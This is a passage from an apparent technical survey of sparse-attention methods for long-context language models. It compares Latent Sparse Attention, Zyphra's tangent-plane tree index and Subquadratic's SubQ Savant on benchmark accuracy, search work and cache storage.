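Qwen3.8-27B reaches ten million tokens using YaRN, while GLM-5.3-Flash needs no extension because it has no explicit position encoding. On RULER at ten million tokens, the Qwen model scored 59.9 with full attention and 63.9 with the flat version of Latent Sparse Attention. With 260 prompts, the margin of error is about six points, so the two scores are indistinguishable. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the flat version stayed within three points of the original up to a million tokens. It trailed by up to eight points between two and five million tokens and was within four points at ten million.

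The tree version's work grows more slowly than the square of the input length, but on GLM-5.3-Flash it scored lower than the flat version beyond a million tokens, with 55.8 against 66.8 at ten million. Unlike DeepSeek and Qwen, Kubicek and colleagues did not train the models further under sparse reading, and they leave open whether doing so would close the gap. A tree over blocks of neighbouring tokens scored only about 63 at a million tokens, where the similarity tree scored 78 on the Qwen model and 88 on GLM-5.3-Flash.

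PaperTrail is harder than RULER. In one of its trails, described by 机器之心, an invented paper reports a result, and Kubicek and colleagues insert passages citing it into real papers. A few weeks later, another invented paper corrects the value and renames the method, but some later papers still cite the old value. A ten-million-token sample contains roughly 400 to 465 papers. At that length the Qwen model scored 19.8 with full attention and 29.1 with Latent Sparse Attention. Attending to less of the input helped, but the model still failed about seven questions in ten.

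Kubicek and colleagues also trained a hybrid model with half a billion parameters from scratch, using the flat search and only the next-token loss. It reached the same loss as full attention (1.085) on texts of 128,000 tokens and scored 32.2 on RULER, against 34.7 for full attention.

### Zyphra's tree

Lufkin and colleagues, at the company Zyphra, keep blocks of neighbouring tokens and improve the summaries instead. For a block of keys $k_j$ of dimension $d$, the ideal score for ranking it is again the logarithm of its unnormalised attention weight:

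$$F(q) = \ln \sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$$

As a function of the query $q$, this is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. A flat plane that touches it at one point therefore lies below it at every other point. Such a tangent plane is cheap to store, since it takes one vector and one number. The model builds it from a reference query $\hat q$, which it learns in training:

1. Score the block's keys with $\hat q$ and turn the scores into weights $p_j$ with a softmax.
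2. Take the weighted average of the keys, $\hat k = \sum_j p_j k_j$, as the summary key.
3. Store the entropy of the weights, $\hat b = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, alongside it.
4. Estimate the block's score for any later query as $q \cdot \hat k/\sqrt{d} + \hat b$.
5. Repeat this with up to 16 reference queries, and use the highest of the estimates.

Suppose a block has two keys, 1 and −1, and ignore the factor $\sqrt{d}$. A tangent at $\hat q = 3$ has a summary key of 0.995 and an entropy of 0.017. For a query of 4 it gives 3.998, close to the true value of 4.000. For a query of −4 it gives −3.96, but the true value is again 4.000. Adding a second tangent at −3 corrects this. A plain average of the keys would be zero, so it would score zero for every query.

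HiLS, the block method that adds an entropy to its score, in effect uses a single tangent per block. Zyphra's design uses several and applies the same construction to the summaries, which gives a tree. In its deepest version, the tree has six levels built from blocks of four, so a top node covers 4,096 tokens. A query scores the top nodes and keeps the top-p set by estimated weight. It repeats this below the nodes it kept, down to the tokens. The number of tokens a query reads can therefore vary, unlike in designs with a fixed $k$.

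Lufkin and colleagues fitted this tree to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by training only the reference queries on a billion tokens. These queries add 81,920 parameters to a model of 35 billion. With $p = 0.95$ and six levels, the model scored 93.3% on RULER, compared with 96.0% for full attention, while reading 1 to 6% of the keys. Results on reasoning and coding were within noise of full attention. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, which has no explicit position encoding, lost more points on RULER, much as GLM-5.3-Flash did with the similarity tree.

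Zyphra's researchers also trained MiniMax's indexer on the same model. On LongBench v2, where both methods read about 1% of the text, Zyphra's indexer scored 12.7 points higher, and it was also well ahead on RULER. MiniMax's indexer had 40 times as much training data, but it was trained only by distillation, with the rest of the model frozen. Lai and colleagues follow distillation with joint training, and the Qwen team's experiments show how much joint training can recover. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Zyphra's index works on an unmodified model, but weaker evidence about MiniMax's method as MiniMax uses it.

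Choosing $p$ becomes harder as the tree gets deeper. Each level keeps only a fraction $p$ of the weight that reached it, so six levels keep about 74% at $p = 0.95$ and about 12% at $p = 0.7$. With $p = 0.7$, the six-level tree solved 44% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 93% for full attention. Raising $p$ towards 1 as the tree grows would protect accuracy, but the upper levels would then select nearly everything and the work would become quadratic again. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that $p$ has to change with depth at a rate that depends on the text, but they have data only up to 256,000 tokens.

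Their speeds are predictions from a roofline model, which estimates time from the number of operations, the memory traffic and the limits of the processor. They did not release optimised code. For a lighter tree with one reference query, the roofline model predicts that decoding becomes faster than full attention at about 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax's method at about 480,000. At a billion tokens, it predicts decoding 52 to 58 times as fast as MiniMax's method.

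### SubQ Savant

On 2 December 2026 the startup Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, which accepts four million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% across all 13 RULER tasks at that length, and 68% on LongBench v2. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 93.0 on RULER between 512,000 and a million tokens. Savant is the strongest published example of a model holding its RULER score well past a million tokens, although RULER's tasks are easier than PaperTrail's.

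Subquadratic says its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, chooses positions by content, and that the work of both choosing and reading them grows linearly with the length of the text. It trains the model with this attention directly, on sequences of several million tokens. The company counts 23 times fewer operations per attention layer than for full attention at 128,000 tokens, and 575 times fewer at four million. That ratio grew 25-fold while the text grew about 31-fold, which is close to what linear growth would give. The first token took 10.3 seconds at a million tokens and 45 seconds at four million, or 4.4 times as long for four times the text. However, a scanning indexer's time can also seem to grow linearly over a short range. GLM-5.3-Flash's original attention took 2.1 times as long when the text doubled to a million tokens, and the quadratic part became clear only at ten million,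 where it took 25 times as long as at one million.

The announcement does not explain how a query finds its keys with constant work, which is less than even a tree needs. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) gives a few more details about an earlier model. The company reports that it took an open-weight model, replaced its full attention, extended the context in stages to two million tokens, and continued pretraining on about a trillion tokens of long books, documents and code. The resulting model found 98% of single needles at 12 million tokens while computing 0.13% of the possible attention pairs. Finding a single needle is the easiest of these tests, and the company reports RULER results for that model only at 128,000 tokens.

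Savant's window is smaller than the 12 million tokens that Subquadratic offered at its launch in May. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told SiliconANGLE (Dotson, 2026) that he wanted customers to get used to four million first. The companies he has worked with usually limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million.

### Work and storage

The methods differ in how their search work grows and in how far researchers have tested them.

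| Method | Entries a query scores at 1 million tokens | Total search work | Longest accuracy test | Longest speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 1,000,000 | quadratic | 128,000 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 250,000 | quadratic | 1 million | 1 million |
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat | 125,000 | quadratic | 10 million | 10 million |
| AttentionIndex | 7,800 clusters, then 16,000 to 32,000 keys | quadratic | 512,000 on RULER | 1 million |
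| Latent Sparse Attention, tree | about 30,000 | $N \log N$ | 10 million | 10 million |
| Zyphra's tree | depends on $p$ and the text | subquadratic if $p$ suits the depth | 256,000 | none (predicted) |
| SubQ Savant | not published | linear, according to the company | 4 million | 4 million |

None of the methods with a published design stops the cache from growing with the input. Kubicek and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which reduces the work of finding keys but not the memory needed to store them. At ten million tokens, their index adds 246 MiB to the 10 GiB cache of a GLM-5.3-Flash layer, or about 2%. If the text is divided among eight GPUs, each holds 1.25 GiB of that layer's cache and a full copy of the index.

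A tree can need much more. Zyphra's six-level tree stores 16 summary keys for every four tokens and more at the levels above, or about 5.3 key-sized vectors per token. The cache holds two per token, a key and a value, so at equal precision the index is more than two and a half times as large as the cache. The lighter tree in the speed predictions, with one summary for every eight tokens, adds only about 7% to the cache's size.

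DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens to shrink the store, but only by a constant factor, so the 3 GB that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs for a million tokens would grow to about 31 GB for ten million. DeepSeek-AI also writes the merged entries to disk, so a later request with the same opening text can load them instead of repeating the prefill.
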